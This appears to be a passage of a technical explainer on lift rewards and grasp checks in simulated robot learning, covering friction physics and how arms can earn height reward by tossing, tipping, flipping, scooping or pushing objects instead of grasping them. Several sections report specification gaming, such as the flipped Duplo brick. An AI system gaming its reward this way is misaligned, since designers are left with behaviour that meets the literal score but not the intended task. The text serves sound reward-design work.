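# Grasp checks in robot lifting rewards: how they block throwing and pushing, and what they miss

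## What is a lift reward, and what does it mean to hold an object?

A lift reward is a rule that scores a robot for raising an object during training. The score either increases with the object's height or is awarded once the height passes a threshold. Engineers use lift rewards to teach simulated robot arms to pick things up, often as a first exercise before stacking or assembly. The rule measures only the object's position, and an object can leave the table without being gripped. Many designers therefore add a grasp check, which tests at each time step whether the robot is holding the object. The requirements for this test depend partly on how reinforcement learning works and partly on friction.

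### How reinforcement learning trains a simulated arm

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, the learner, called the agent, receives an observation and chooses an action. In the block-lifting exercise of SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a physics simulator, the observation contains the arm's joint positions and velocities, the pose of a cube (its position and orientation), and the displacement between cube and hand. The action contains a target velocity for each of seven joints and a torque for each of two fingers. The simulator then advances the physics by a fraction of a second and returns a new observation and a single number, the reward.

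The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a function from observations to actions that is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, which OpenAI's introductory guide *Part 1* defines as the reward accumulated over an episode (one attempt at the task, from reset to end). The simplest return is a plain sum, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. The discounted version multiplies the reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count more. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

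The return adds up rewards over steps, which matters a good deal for lifting. In the running example in the documentation of robosuite, a simulation framework for robot learning, two arms act 20 times a second for 200 steps, or ten seconds, and the episode runs to its end even if the arms complete the task early. If such an environment rewards height, the agent receives that reward at every step the object stays up, so it gets a higher return by lifting early and keeping the object in the air.

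The agent has only the reward number and many attempts to find out what raises it. Nothing in this loop represents picking something up. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for …* (2020) is typical in scale. It trained a simulated Franka Panda arm to lift a cube over 10 million time steps, at 600 steps per episode, or about 16,700 attempts.

A reward can be sparse or dense. A sparse reward is nonzero only when the success condition holds, which is the test that decides whether an episode counts as solved. It is easy to write but hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never closes two fingers around a cube and raises it, so nearly every episode returns zero and the algorithm has no better and worse attempts to compare. A dense reward gives credit for partial progress at every time step, so the algorithm can compare attempts even when none of them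 succeeds. However, the designer must decide what counts as progress, and can decide wrongly. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions from task descriptions, starts from the problem that sparse rewards provide too little guidance for many real-world tasks, while dense ones take elaborate design.

### The usual parts of a lifting reward

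Dense rewards for lifting mostly follow the order of the movement: reach for the object, grasp it, lift it, carry it to a goal. SAPIEN's reward has terms only for reaching and lifting. The reach term is 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres between the hand and the cube, and tanh rises from 0 and levels off towards 1. This term is about 0.005 at a distance of 30 cm, 0.24 at 10 cm and 0.90 at 1 cm. The lift term is the cube's rise above its resting height, divided by 2 cm. Once the cube has risen more than 2 cm, the environment adds 100 to the reward and marks the episode as done.

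In robosuite, the block-lifting task also has a grasp term, and the pick-and-place task, where the arm must put objects into bins, has all four parts. The values below apply before robosuite rescales the total.

| Part | robosuite, block lifting | robosuite, pick-and-place | SAPIEN, block lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| Grasp | 0.25 | 0.35 | none |
| Lift | 1 once the cube is up | 0.35 to 0.5, only during a grasp | 1 for every 2 cm of rise |
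| Move to goal | none | 0.5 to 0.7, only once the object is up | none |
| Combination | sum of the parts | largest part; 1 for an object in its bin | sum, plus 100 on success |

Robosuite's pick-and-place reward gives nothing for height unless the gripper is grasping the object. Its block-lifting reward adds separate terms for height and grasping, so a cube raised without a grasp loses at most 0.25 of a possible 2.25 for that. Weights can favor lifting even more. *Franka Lift Cube*, a task from the MotrixLab simulation suite, gives the approach to the cube a weight of 1.5 and the lift a weight of 30. It gives the lift reward when the cube is above 4 cm and the hand is within 5 cm of it, but doesn't check whether the fingers have closed on anything.

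### Why height stands in for "picked up"

Raising the goal above the table prevents the robot from getting the object there just by pushing it along the surface. In the easiest level of the 2020 Real Robot Challenge, the goal lay on the table, and the competition's *Details of the Tasks* points out that the robot could push the object to it. The next level put the goal 8.25 cm up.

A height reward is also easy to compute. Height is one coordinate of the object's position, and the simulator provides its exact value at every step. It changes continuously, so it can serve as a dense reward, and adding a threshold turns it into a success condition. The designer doesn't have to specify which fingers should touch the object or where, and the same line of code works for a cube and a mug. Benchmarks have adopted it widely. *robosuite* (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes its block-lifting task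 as raising a cube above a certain height. DexSuite, which has a similar task, counts an episode as a success when the cube is within a tolerance of the target height and within 5 cm of the target horizontally, and it lists no condition on the grasp.

### The physics of holding

When a finger presses on a surface, the contact force has a component perpendicular to the surface, called the normal force, and a component along it, which friction supplies. Northwestern University's *Chapter 12*, the web companion to a robotics textbook, uses the standard Coulomb model, in which friction is proportional to the normal force. A contact can therefore transmit a sideways force of up to μ times the normal force N without slipping, where μ is the friction coefficient. If the permitted forces are drawn as arrows from the contact point, they fill a cone around the perpendicular. This is the friction cone,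 and its half-angle is the arctangent of μ. At μ = 0.3 the half-angle is about 17 degrees. At μ = 1, the default for surfaces in SAPIEN's tutorial, it is 45 degrees, which makes objects in that simulation much easier to hold.

One finger pressing on the side of a free cube pushes it away, but a second finger on the far side can cancel the push. Grippers therefore use opposing contacts, which are on roughly opposite sides of the object and press towards each other. Ideally, the perpendiculars to the surface at the two contacts point in exactly opposite directions along the line that joins the contacts. MIT's *Robotic Manipulation* recommends this as a rule of thumb for two-finger grippers. With friction, the two forces can still cancel when the contacts are out of line, as long as the joining line lies inside both friction cones. For a cube 4 cm wide at μ = 0.3, the fingertips can be up to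 1.2 cm out of line (4 cm × 0.3).

How hard must the fingers squeeze? Suppose a cube of mass m hangs between two fingers that press on its vertical sides, each with normal force N:

- Gravity pulls the cube down with a force mg, where g is 9.81 m/s².
- Each contact can supply an upward friction force of at most μN, so the two together supply at most 2μN.
- The cube stays put if 2μN ≥ mg, and the smallest sufficient force per finger is N = mg/(2μ).

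A 50 g cube weighs 0.49 N. If the cube is at rest or moving steadily, each finger must press with 0.49/0.6, or about 0.8 N, at μ = 0.3, and with about 0.25 N at μ = 1. If the arm accelerates the cube upwards at a rate a, each finger must press with m(g + a)/(2μ). At μ = 0.3, an acceleration of 5 m/s² raises this force to about 1.2 N. The formula gives zero for an object in free fall, where a = −g, so an object can be high in the air without being gripped.

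A grasp must at least bear the object's weight, but a bump or a twist can still dislodge an object held this way. Robotics has a stricter criterion called force closure. *The Synthesis of Force-Closure Grasps in the Plane* (Nguyen, 1985) defines a force-closure grasp as one whose contacts can exert any force and any moment (turning force) on the object. Equivalently, the grasp can resist any motion of the object, given enough grip force.

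A two-finger gripper meets this standard only if its fingertips resist twisting. As MIT explains, two point contacts cannot resist a torque about the line that joins them, so a cube pinched off-centre would swing about that line however hard the fingers squeezed. Rubber fingertips flatten against the surface and form a contact patch that resists twisting, and a firmer squeeze increases that resistance. A simulated gripper can therefore stop the swing only if the simulator gives its contacts resistance to twisting.

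A grip can be more or less secure. Two fingers may touch opposite sides of an object without pressing hard enough to carry its weight, or they may carry the weight but drop the object when it is bumped. Anyone who writes a grasp check has to choose how secure a grip must be to count as holding, and that choice depends on which quantities are available to the check.

### What a simulator can report and a robot usually cannot

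In simulation, a reward function can read almost all of the physical state. Zhu and colleagues note that MuJoCo, the physics engine beneath robosuite, resolves and sets joint positions and velocities itself instead of getting them from sensors. It also sets the object's pose and velocity, and it computes the contact forces that keep solid bodies from passing through one another. A reward function can look up the force between each finger and the cube separately, as well as the force between the cube and the table.

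A real robot has to estimate these quantities. It uses cameras to locate the object, and MIT notes that real depth sensors need high-quality calibration and give messy measurements, while a simulator's are perfect. The Max Planck Society offers a cube-lifting task both in simulation and on a real robot. The cube is 6.5 cm wide, weighs about 94 g, and has a different colour on each side to help the cameras track it.

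Forces are even harder to measure, because the force-torque sensor that many arms carry at the wrist measures only the total load on the hand. When two fingers squeeze a 50 g cube with 0.8 N each, they push in opposite directions and the two forces cancel at the wrist. The cube adds only its weight, 0.49 N, to the sensor's reading, just as it would if it were lying on top of closed fingers. To tell the two cases apart from forces alone, the robot needs touch or pressure sensors in the fingers, which many grippers lack.

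This limit affects the policy more than the reward. OpenAI distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from an observation, which may leave things out. The training code can compute the reward from the full state while the policy receives only camera images. The policy runs without a reward after training, so a designer can use exact contact forces to train a policy for a robot that has no sense of touch. The limit does affect the reward when the robot trains on real hardware, or when someone wants to score its attempts there automatically.

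### The gap between height and holding

Success conditions often ignore contact, even in simulation, where contact information is readily available. In robosuite's two-arm lifting task, the written goal is for each arm to grab one handle of a pot and for the two to raise it together, keeping it level. The success condition in the code checks only that the pot is more than 10 cm above the table. Before the pot reaches that height, touching the handles earns a partial reward. Above it, the reward depends only on height and tilt, so a level pot earns the full amount whether or not the hands are holding it.

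Height is necessary for a successful lift but not sufficient. Inferring that an object is held because it is high requires assumptions that usually go unstated. If an object is at rest above the table, something must be supporting it, and if only the robot is touching it, that support comes from the robot. A height reading does not show that the object is at rest or that only the robot is touching it. Even if both were true, the object could be resting on the robot without being gripped.

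## How can a robot earn height without grasping?

A robot can earn a lift reward with any motion that raises the object, even without grasping it. The arm can strike the object, tip it onto an edge, trap it against a wall or get underneath it. If the goal is low enough, the arm can push the object there along the table. These behaviours differ in how high they raise the object and how long it stays up, which determines whether a given reward makes them worth learning.

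### Tossing and batting

Suppose the hand knocks a block upwards off the table at speed v. Without air resistance, its height after t seconds is vt − gt²/2. The block peaks at v²/(2g) and lands after 2v/g seconds. Its average height over the flight is v²/(3g), two-thirds of the peak. At 2 m/s the block peaks at 20 cm, averages about 14 cm and stays up for 0.41 s. During the flight, the robot earns more per step on average than it would by gripping the block and holding it steady at 10 cm. The two averages are equal at a launch speed of about 1.7 m/s.

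However, the return sums the reward over the whole episode, and a tossed block is in the air only briefly. A toss earns the block's average height times its flight time, or 2v³/(3g²) for launch speed v, so doubling the launch speed multiplies the total by eight. The table assumes a reward equal to the block's height, with no discounting.

| Launch speed | Flight time | Peak height | Average height | Time at 10 cm that earns the same |
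|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.20 s | 5 cm | 3 cm | 0.07 s |
| 2 m/s | 0.41 s | 20 cm | 14 cm | 0.55 s |
| 3 m/s | 0.61 s | 46 cm | 31 cm | 1.9 s |
| 4 m/s | 0.82 s | 82 cm | 54 cm | 4.4 s |
| 5 m/s | 1.02 s | 127 cm | 85 cm | 8.7 s |

In a ten-second episode, a competent grasp earns much more than one toss at 2 m/s. To match the grasp with repeated tosses, the arm would have to hit the block again within 0.15 s of each landing. But a single throw at 5.2 m/s earns as much as holding the block at 10 cm for all ten seconds. The hand can move more slowly than the block, because a heavy hand striking a light block can launch it at up to twice the hand's speed if the collision is perfectly elastic.

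A cap on the height term removes the extra reward for throwing an object above the cap. *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* (2026), which trains humanlike robot hands, uses such a cap. With a cap at 10 cm, the average for the 2 m/s toss falls to 8.6 cm, and no toss can beat a steady hold at the cap. *GOTT* (2026) clips its lift term specifically to prevent extra reward for throwing the object upward, and also rewards height only during a grasp. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (2021) gets a similar effect by using the negative distance between the object's height and the goal height as the reward, so overshooting lowers the reward as much as falling short by the same distance.

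Under all three formulas, a toss earns less reward than a good hold, but without a grasp condition it earns more than leaving the object alone. With the distance formula, a toss that peaks at the goal height cuts the average penalty during the flight to a third of its value when the object is on the table. An agent that has not yet learned to grasp therefore still increases its reward by hitting the object.

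### A bonus that ends the episode

A robot can earn the height reward by tossing a block if the episode ends before the block falls. SAPIEN's block-lifting tutorial works this way, with a bonus of 100 for a rise of 2 cm. Reaching 2 cm takes a launch speed of √(2g × 0.02 m), or about 0.63 m/s, which gives a 50 g cube about 0.01 J of kinetic energy.

In practice the launch has to be somewhat faster, because the code checks the height only once per action, which is every 0.2 s (20 physics steps of 0.01 s). A cube launched at 0.63 m/s spends about 0.014 s above the line, so the chance that a check happens during that time is about 1 in 15. At 0.8 m/s the chance is about even. Above roughly 1.16 m/s the cube stays above the line for longer than 0.2 s, so at least one check always happens while it is there.

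An arm that grasps the cube and raises it gets the same 100. It may earn slightly more on the way from the reach and lift terms, which together add less than 2 per action until the cube crosses the line. An arm that bats the cube may get the bonus a few actions sooner, which discounting favours. These differences are only a few points out of 100, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer the grasp. Hovering beside the cube earns less than 1 per action, so the bonus exceeds the reward from 20 seconds of hovering.

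The tutorial shows only an arm moving at random, so this loophole is inferred from the code, not observed. A newer edition of SAPIEN's documentation keeps the same rule, and research environments use similar ones. *Efficient Representations of Object Geometry for Reinforcement Learning of Interactive Grasping Policies* (2022) counts an attempt as successful, and ends the episode, when the object has risen by a target height. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a successful lift ends the simulated episode, and the reward term for success checks only whether the block's height is between 17 and 23 cm. Tossing a block to 17 cm takes a launch speed of about 1.8 m/s. That is only about three times the speed needed to reach a 2 cm threshold, although the height is 8.5 times as great.

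### Tipping and flipping

Many lift rewards use the height of the object's centre, which rises when the object tilts. The centre of a cube with side 2a is at height a when the cube lies flat, about 1.41a when it balances on an edge, and about 1.73a when it balances on a corner. The centre can therefore rise by up to 0.73a, about 37% of the cube's side, without the cube leaving the table. A safe height threshold has to exceed that rise, with some margin for bouncing.

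When SAPIEN's 4 cm cube rests on an edge, its centre is 0.8 cm higher than when it lies flat, and the robot earns 0.41 per action from the lift term. On a corner, the centre is 1.5 cm higher and the robot earns 0.73. Neither pose reaches the 2 cm line for the bonus, so tipping earns only part of the lift term. The same line would be too low to rule out tipping for a cube with a side of more than 5.5 cm. The centre of the Max Planck Society's 6.5 cm cube, for example, rises 2.4 cm when the cube stands on a corner.

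A robot can tip a cube with one finger. If a smooth finger pushes slowly and horizontally at height h on a cube of side 2a, the cube starts to slide when the force reaches μmg and starts to tip when it reaches mga/h. It tips first if h is greater than a/μ. At μ = 1, the value set in SAPIEN's tutorial, any push above mid-height tips the cube. At μ = 0.3, the finger would have to push above 3.3a, which is higher than the top of the cube, so the cube slides instead.

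*Learning Pregrasp Manipulation of Objects from Ungraspable Poses* (2020) deliberately trains an arm to tip objects up so that a gripper can then grasp them. The reward is the object's weighted pitch angle minus the weighted distance between hand and object. With this reward, the arm learned to tip up rigid objects by pushing them. An agent can evidently learn this motion without grasping, and a reward for the height of the object's centre would also reward much of it.

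Long objects make the problem worse because the robot can stand them on end. Tipping a 4 × 4 × 12 cm box upright from its side raises its centre from 2 cm to 6 cm above the table, and the box stays there unaided. The robot can also gain height by turning a cube over if the reward is based on the height of the centre of the cube's bottom face. That point starts at zero, rises to as much as 2.45a during the turn, and ends at 2a, where a is half the cube's edge length. The robot then keeps earning reward while the cube rests on the table.

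### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated three-fingered arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. One part of their reward gave 0.25 per step for a grasp, which the code inferred from the brick's height, and 1 for a completed stack. While they were designing the reward, an agent earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. They attribute this to the code calculating the reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick", but don't say which point that was.

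The case became widely known through *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's essay on behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. According to the essay, the agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block over instead of picking it up and stacking it. The two accounts agree if the wrong reference point lay on the bottom face.

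They suggest different remedies, though. In the 2017 account, the flip is a coding mistake that could be fixed by moving the reference point to the middle of the brick. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as an incomplete description of the task. They write that a fuller description would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Either change would stop the flip from earning the full reward, but neither checks whether the arm is holding anything.

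The published reward has the same gap. It counts the brick as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, on the grounds that this is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". A brick launched upward at 0.77 m/s also reaches that height. Such a toss earns less than holding the brick only because the episode continues for 150 steps of 0.05 s. A toss at 2 m/s keeps the brick above 3 cm for seven or eight steps and earns at most 2, whereas holding it there for 100 steps earns 25.

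Popov and colleagues report that their trained policies succeeded at grasping in 99.2% of 1,000 random starts and at the full stacking task in 95.5%. They judged grasping success by the brick's height, so the 99.2% figure alone does not show that the arm held the brick. The stacking figure is better evidence, because placing one brick accurately on another almost certainly takes a controlled grip.

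### Wedging and scooping

A single finger can hold an object against another surface, such as a wall, the side of a bin or the robot's own base. When a finger presses a cube against a wall with force N, the wall pushes back with N, and friction at the two contacts can carry the cube's weight as it does between two fingers.

Raising the cube is harder because the wall doesn't move with it. If the finger presses with force N, friction with the wall pulls the sliding cube down with a force μ_w·N, while the finger can pull it up with at most μ_f·N. The finger needs a higher friction coefficient than the wall and must press with at least mg/(μ_f − μ_w), which is 0.7 N for a 50 g cube with μ_f = 1 and μ_w = 0.3. If both surfaces have the same friction, as in SAPIEN's tutorial, the finger cannot drag the cube up a wall by friction alone and has to catch an edge or push from below. Wedging the cube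 between two parts of the hand avoids this problem because both surfaces rise with the arm.

An object can also ride on top of the hand. It stays there as long as the hand's surface tilts by less than the friction cone's half-angle. If the surface is level, the hand can accelerate sideways at up to μg, or 2.9 m/s² at μ = 0.3, before the object slips. A scooped object can stay up for the rest of the episode, so a reward based only on height is as large for a scooped object as for a gripped one.

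*Scoop-and-Toss* (Kang, Baek and Lee, 2025) shows that an agent can learn to scoop from a reward with no term for scooping. The simulated four-legged robot had a passive scoop on one leg, a tray on its back and no gripper. Its task was to pick up objects and throw them into the tray. The main reward term was w₁·h·exp(−w₂·d), where h is the object's height, d is its distance from the tray, and w₁ and w₂ are constants. Landing the object in the tray earned a bonus. The robot learned to scoop because the object gained much height only once the scoop supported it. In tests with a 4 cm cube weighing 96 g, placed anywhere except behind the robot, it got the cube into the tray in 98% of trials. The designers wanted the robot to scoop, but the same incentive would work against a designer who wanted a grasp if the robot's hand had a suitable flat surface.

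### Shoving the object to the goal

Pushing an object along a table earns nothing from a height reward unless the object tips or climbs something, but it does earn reward when the reward is based on distance to a goal point. If the goal is 10 cm above the object's starting height and 20 cm to the side, the object starts 22.4 cm away. Pushing it to the spot directly below the goal leaves it 10 cm away, which cuts the distance by more than half without lifting the object.

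Pushing can count as full success if the tolerance is generous. With a 5 cm tolerance, pushing alone can reach any goal less than 5 cm above the object's resting position. Some pick-and-place tasks deliberately put some goals on the table so that training can succeed without starting any episode with the object already grasped. If half the goals are on the table, a policy that can only push can score up to 50%, and an average success rate doesn't show whether it ever lifts the object.

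### First-hand reports of throwing and pushing

A precaution against throwing, such as *GOTT*'s clip, shows that its designers considered the behaviour worth preventing, but not that it happened. Some first-hand reports describe robots throwing or knocking objects, but few describe an agent exploiting a lift reward.

The closest case comes from Kang and colleagues, who removed parts of their reward one at a time. Without the distance factor, the robot reached the object in only 20% of trials, never scooped it, and tossed it in 1%. In the toss, the edge of the scoop struck the object and flung it to a height of 0.89 m, which takes a launch speed of about 4 m/s. Kang and colleagues attribute this to optimising height alone. This is documented batting, but the robot could not have grasped the object, and a behaviour seen in 1% of trials looks more like failed training than a strategy.

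Frizza (2026), in *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, trained a small simulated arm to lift a cube, and some runs crashed when the simulator produced invalid numbers. Recordings of the moments before the crashes showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the robot's base and the cube shooting out at high speed. He traced the problem to contacts he had made very stiff, so even a slight overlap between two bodies produced a large force pushing them apart. There is no indication in his account that the agent gained reward from the launch.

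Classmethod's *Isaac Lab and PPO-Based Reinforcement Learning Project for Bottle Grasping and Lifting* (2026), a development log about a simulated humanoid robot, describes a case of pushing. The arm followed a fixed path, and the learned policy only corrected the fingers. When the bottle's starting position varied by up to 1.5 cm in each horizontal direction, training reached a mean reward of about +0.91 with no successful lifts. Playback showed the hand reaching the bottle from the wrong position and pushing it away or knocking it over. The policy could not have corrected the approach because it did not control the arm's path. The run shows that reward can become positive without any lifts, but it does not show that the agent pushed the bottle to earn reward.

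A hobbyist built a simulated arm that flung a pancake out of its pan as far as it could. The arm earned a small reward for every frame until the pancake hit the floor, so the throw was rewarded for time in the air, not height. The hobbyist noted that keeping the pancake in the pan would have earned more.

Among these reports, only the flipped brick is a well-documented exploit of a lift reward. *Scoop-and-Toss* documents one rare fling by a robot without a gripper, and the launched block and the toppled bottles look like accidents. None of the reports describes a gripper arm that settled on throwing because it was rewarded for height. That story is plausible, since some published reward functions would reward throwing, but for now it is unconfirmed.

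### Why training finds collisions first

For an untrained arm, hitting a cube is much easier than grasping it. The hand hits the cube if it passes through the space the cube occupies, but to lift it, the fingers must arrive open, sit on either side of the cube, close, and stay closed while the arm rises. Suppose, for illustration, that one random episode in ten produces a collision, and that each of three further conditions for a lift is then met one time in ten, so that a lift occurs once in 10,000 episodes. If the arm never improved, a training run of 16,700 episodes, the length of the cube-lifting experiment described earlier, would contain about 1,670 collisions and one or two lifts.

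Most collisions only slide the cube, but some tip it or make it hop, and a dense lift reward increases with every millimetre it rises. The algorithm then makes the rewarded movements more common in the next batch of attempts. Grasps may even become rarer, because a fast-moving hand knocks the cube away before the fingers can close. Training can therefore settle on hitting the cube even when grasping it would earn a higher return. The pancake arm's builder suspected the same kind of problem.

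Experiments by Popov and colleagues suggest how much practice grasping takes. They first rewarded a robot arm only when the brick was more than 3 cm above the table. With a standard learning algorithm that updated its networks once per time step, only a few agents had learned to grasp after a million steps. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after about 300,000 steps, or 2,000 episodes. In the full stacking task, the arm learned to grasp much sooner when it was also rewarded for bringing its hand close to the brick. The more time the hand spends near the brick, the more chances it has to grasp it or hit it.

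*See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* includes a height term partly because it aids exploration at the start of training. An agent that happens to lift the object slightly gets some reward immediately and can improve on that lift. However, it gets the same height reward if it accidentally knocks the object to the same height.

Sometimes an agent fails to grasp because the simulation makes grasping impossible. Frizza spent a long time adjusting the reward to stop the arm from merely hovering near the cube. He then found that he could not pick up the cube even when he operated the simulated arm manually, because the fingers sank into it and friction did not work properly. After he simplified the finger shapes, changed the friction settings and reduced the arm's jitter, the policy learned best with the original reward. Until the fingers can hold the cube, hitting or tipping it may be the agent's only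 way to earn height.

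## Which finger contacts should count as a grasp?

The loosest grasp checks use only finger positions. Stricter ones also require contact with the object, a minimum force, or forces that point in suitable directions. Checks that are too loose pass in some cases where the robot isn't holding the object (false positives), while checks that are too strict reject some real grasps (false negatives).

The table applies four checks to a two-finger gripper and a cube. It assumes a finger-distance threshold slightly larger than the cube's width.

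| Situation | Fingers close together | Any touch | Both pads touch | Both pads press inwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pinch from opposite sides | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Pads brush opposite sides without squeezing | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Both pads press down on the cube's top | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| One finger of an open gripper pushes the cube | fail | pass | fail | fail |
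| Cube in flight, gripper closed | pass | fail | fail | fail |

A cube in flight touches nothing, so any check that requires contact fails until the cube lands or the hand catches it. Contact checks differ in how they treat a hand that touches the cube without holding it.

### Fingers close together

The weakest check needs no contact information. Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*, trained a simulated Kinova JACO arm to pick up a rectangular prism and stack it on a cube. They split the task into stages with separate rewards. In the lifting stage, the fingers count as pinched when the distance p between two opposed fingers is below a threshold ε_p. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but the text defines it this way.) The reward has three levels:

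- Before the fingers are pinched, the agent earns w_p(1 − (p/p_max)^α), which rises as the fingers close.
- Once they are pinched, it earns w_p + w_h(h/h_max)⁴, where h is the prism's height above the ground.
- When h exceeds a threshold, it earns a bonus and the episode ends.

All three amounts shrink linearly over an episode of at most 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds.

The check has no lower limit on p, so a gripper that has closed on nothing passes it. The fourth power reduces the reward for a small hop. At half the target height, the height term is only 1/16 of its maximum. But the bonus depends only on height, so the agent gets it when the prism flies past the threshold, whether or not the fingers are pinched. The bonus is also larger than the total reward the agent could get by staying in the highest-reward state for the rest of the episode.

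A separate rule restrains throwing by ending the episode early if the prism leaves a virtual cylinder centred on its starting position. Gudimella and colleagues set this limit tightly to encourage a straight vertical lift. Batting the prism would usually knock it sideways and end the episode, but a vertical toss would not. The tight limit also slowed learning, and one training run for the lifting stage failed to converge within 7.5 million steps.

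The finished system grasped and stacked the prism in all 500 test episodes, so the loose check evidently did no harm there. The cylinder may have helped, and so may the preceding stage, which lined up the open fingers with the prism before the lift began.

A threshold on the gap between the fingers can miss real grasps of wide objects. Fingers holding a 6 cm block stay 6 cm apart, so the grasp never passes a threshold chosen for a 4 cm block. Raising the threshold to suit the widest object makes the check even looser for narrower ones.

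### Any touch

The simplest contact check passes when any part of the hand touches the object. It almost never misses a real grasp, because a hand cannot hold an object without touching it. But it also passes when the hand is only pushing the object, or when the object is lying on the back of the hand.

Some designers reward the number of contacts instead. *The Role of Tactile Sensing in Learning and Deploying Grasp Refinement Algorithms* (Koenig, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists several such rewards from earlier work. Merzić and colleagues (2019) reward the number of hand links that touch the object. Hu and colleagues (2020) reward the number of contact points but penalise contacts on the outside of the fingers, which a plain count would reward as much as contacts on the inside.

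A designer also has to choose which force to read. In *Get_actor_dof_forces shows only small forces*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, fastblizzard asked how to check for a successful grasp, and one reply suggested the net contact force on each finger. This adds up the forces from everything pressing on the finger, including the table and the other finger, so an empty gripper squeezing its fingers together would register contact. Reading only the force between each finger and the target object avoids this.

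### Touch on both finger pads

A two-finger gripper normally holds an object between the pads on the inner faces of its fingers. If the check requires both pads to touch the object, pushing it with one finger fails the check, and so does wedging it between one finger and a wall. The block lifting task in robosuite gives a reward of 0.25 when the arm "is grasping the cube", but the reward description doesn't list which contacts count.

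Both fingers can touch the cube without gripping it. The pads may brush opposite sides with almost no force, or they may both press on the top face if the gripper comes down with its pads closer together than the cube's width. The check passes in both cases, but the cube stays on the table when the arm rises.

A false positive matters more if the simulation acts on it. In *Pick and place in Space/Zero gravity (0g)*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a robot has to capture a small satellite. One reply recommends detecting closure from the gripper's joint position plus contact on both fingers, then creating a fixed joint between the gripper and the satellite. The satellite then follows the hand, however poor the grip. If a lifting environment used the same shortcut, a brief touch on both pads would be enough to raise the object.

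A check that requires contact with two finger pads gives a false negative when the robot holds the object securely in another way. For example, the gripper might trap a small object between one pad and the palm, or hook one finger through the handle of a mug.

### Force and direction on both fingers

Requiring a minimum force excludes light touches, and checking its direction excludes pads that press on the wrong face. *mani_skill.agents*, part of the documentation for the SAPIEN-based robot-learning framework ManiSkill, describes a method called is_grasping that returns true or false. The method is abstract, so each robot model has to supply its own rule. The caller can name an object to check. If none is named, the method returns true when the robot is grasping anything, so a lift reward should name the object to be lifted.

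A rule for a two-finger gripper can require each finger to push on the object with a force of at least F_min, directed within an angle θ_max of the direction in which that finger closes.

The right value of F_min depends on friction. To hold the 50 g cube from earlier, each finger must press with about 0.8 N at μ = 0.3 and 0.25 N at μ = 1. Suppose F_min is 0.5 N. At μ = 0.3, a squeeze of 0.6 N passes the check while the cube is on the table, but the cube slips when the arm rises. At μ = 1, a squeeze of 0.4 N holds the cube but fails the check.

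The check measures the contact force's angle from the finger's closing direction, so it can reject a pad pressing down on top of the cube, which pushes at about 90 degrees to that direction. If it measured from the perpendicular to the surface instead, any limit wider than the friction cone would pass every contact, because a contact force always lies inside the cone around that perpendicular.

For a cube of mass m held between two vertical pads, each pressing with normal force N, the angle between the contact force and the pad's normal is arctan(mg/(2N)). It is about 7 degrees for the 50 g cube at 2 N per finger. A weaker squeeze gives a larger angle, up to the edge of the friction cone at the weakest grip that still holds the cube. That maximum is 17 degrees at μ = 0.3 and 45 degrees at μ = 1. Setting the angle limit below this maximum would reject some grips that can hold the cube.

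A cube resting across the tops of two level fingers determines how high the limit can be. Each finger pushes the cube straight up, at 90 degrees to the finger's closing direction. If the fingers also try to close, friction on the underside of the cube tilts the forces inwards by up to the half-angle of the friction cone. This can reduce the angle to 73 degrees at μ = 0.3 and to 45 degrees at μ = 1.

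At μ = 0.3, any limit between 17 and 73 degrees accepts every sufficient side grip and rejects every resting cube. At μ = 1, the two ranges of angles meet, so no limit completely separates side grips from resting cubes. A generous limit such as 85 degrees rejects a resting cube only if the inward friction is less than about 9% of the upward force. Raising friction in simulation, which designers often do to make grasping easier, also weakens this check.

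The 0.5 N minimum force helps reject light objects that are only resting on the fingers. A 50 g cube resting on two fingers loads each with 0.25 N, and even full inward friction at μ = 1 raises the force to only 0.35 N. A 200 g object loads each finger with almost 1 N and passes the force check, so the angle limit has to reject it.

Slanted surfaces can cause false negatives. If the object's sides lean 30 degrees away from the pads, then even without friction the contact forces point about 30 degrees away from the closing direction. A tight angle limit that suits cubes could therefore reject a firm grip on a tapered cup.

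### Thumb plus one other finger

A humanlike hand has no single pair of pads to check, so some designers have copied the usual human pinch, which sets the thumb against one or more fingers. In *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simulated multi-fingered hands to reproduce movements from human demonstrations. They give the lift reward only when the thumb and at least one other finger touch the object, a condition they call "Have Touched". They credit the condition to *DexPoint* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) and explain that the extra finger balances the thumb's torque.

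A finger counts as touching the object when its last segment is within 2 mm of the surface. The rule doesn't require any force, so a hand that hovers 1 mm from the object passes. It also doesn't test whether the thumb and finger oppose each other, so a hand with its thumb and index finger on top of a box passes.

The lift reward has two parts, which meet at a height of 2 cm. Up to that height, the agent earns 100 times the object's rise in metres, which reaches 2 at the changeover. Above it, the reward is

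15 − min(5, 10G) − min(5, 50d),

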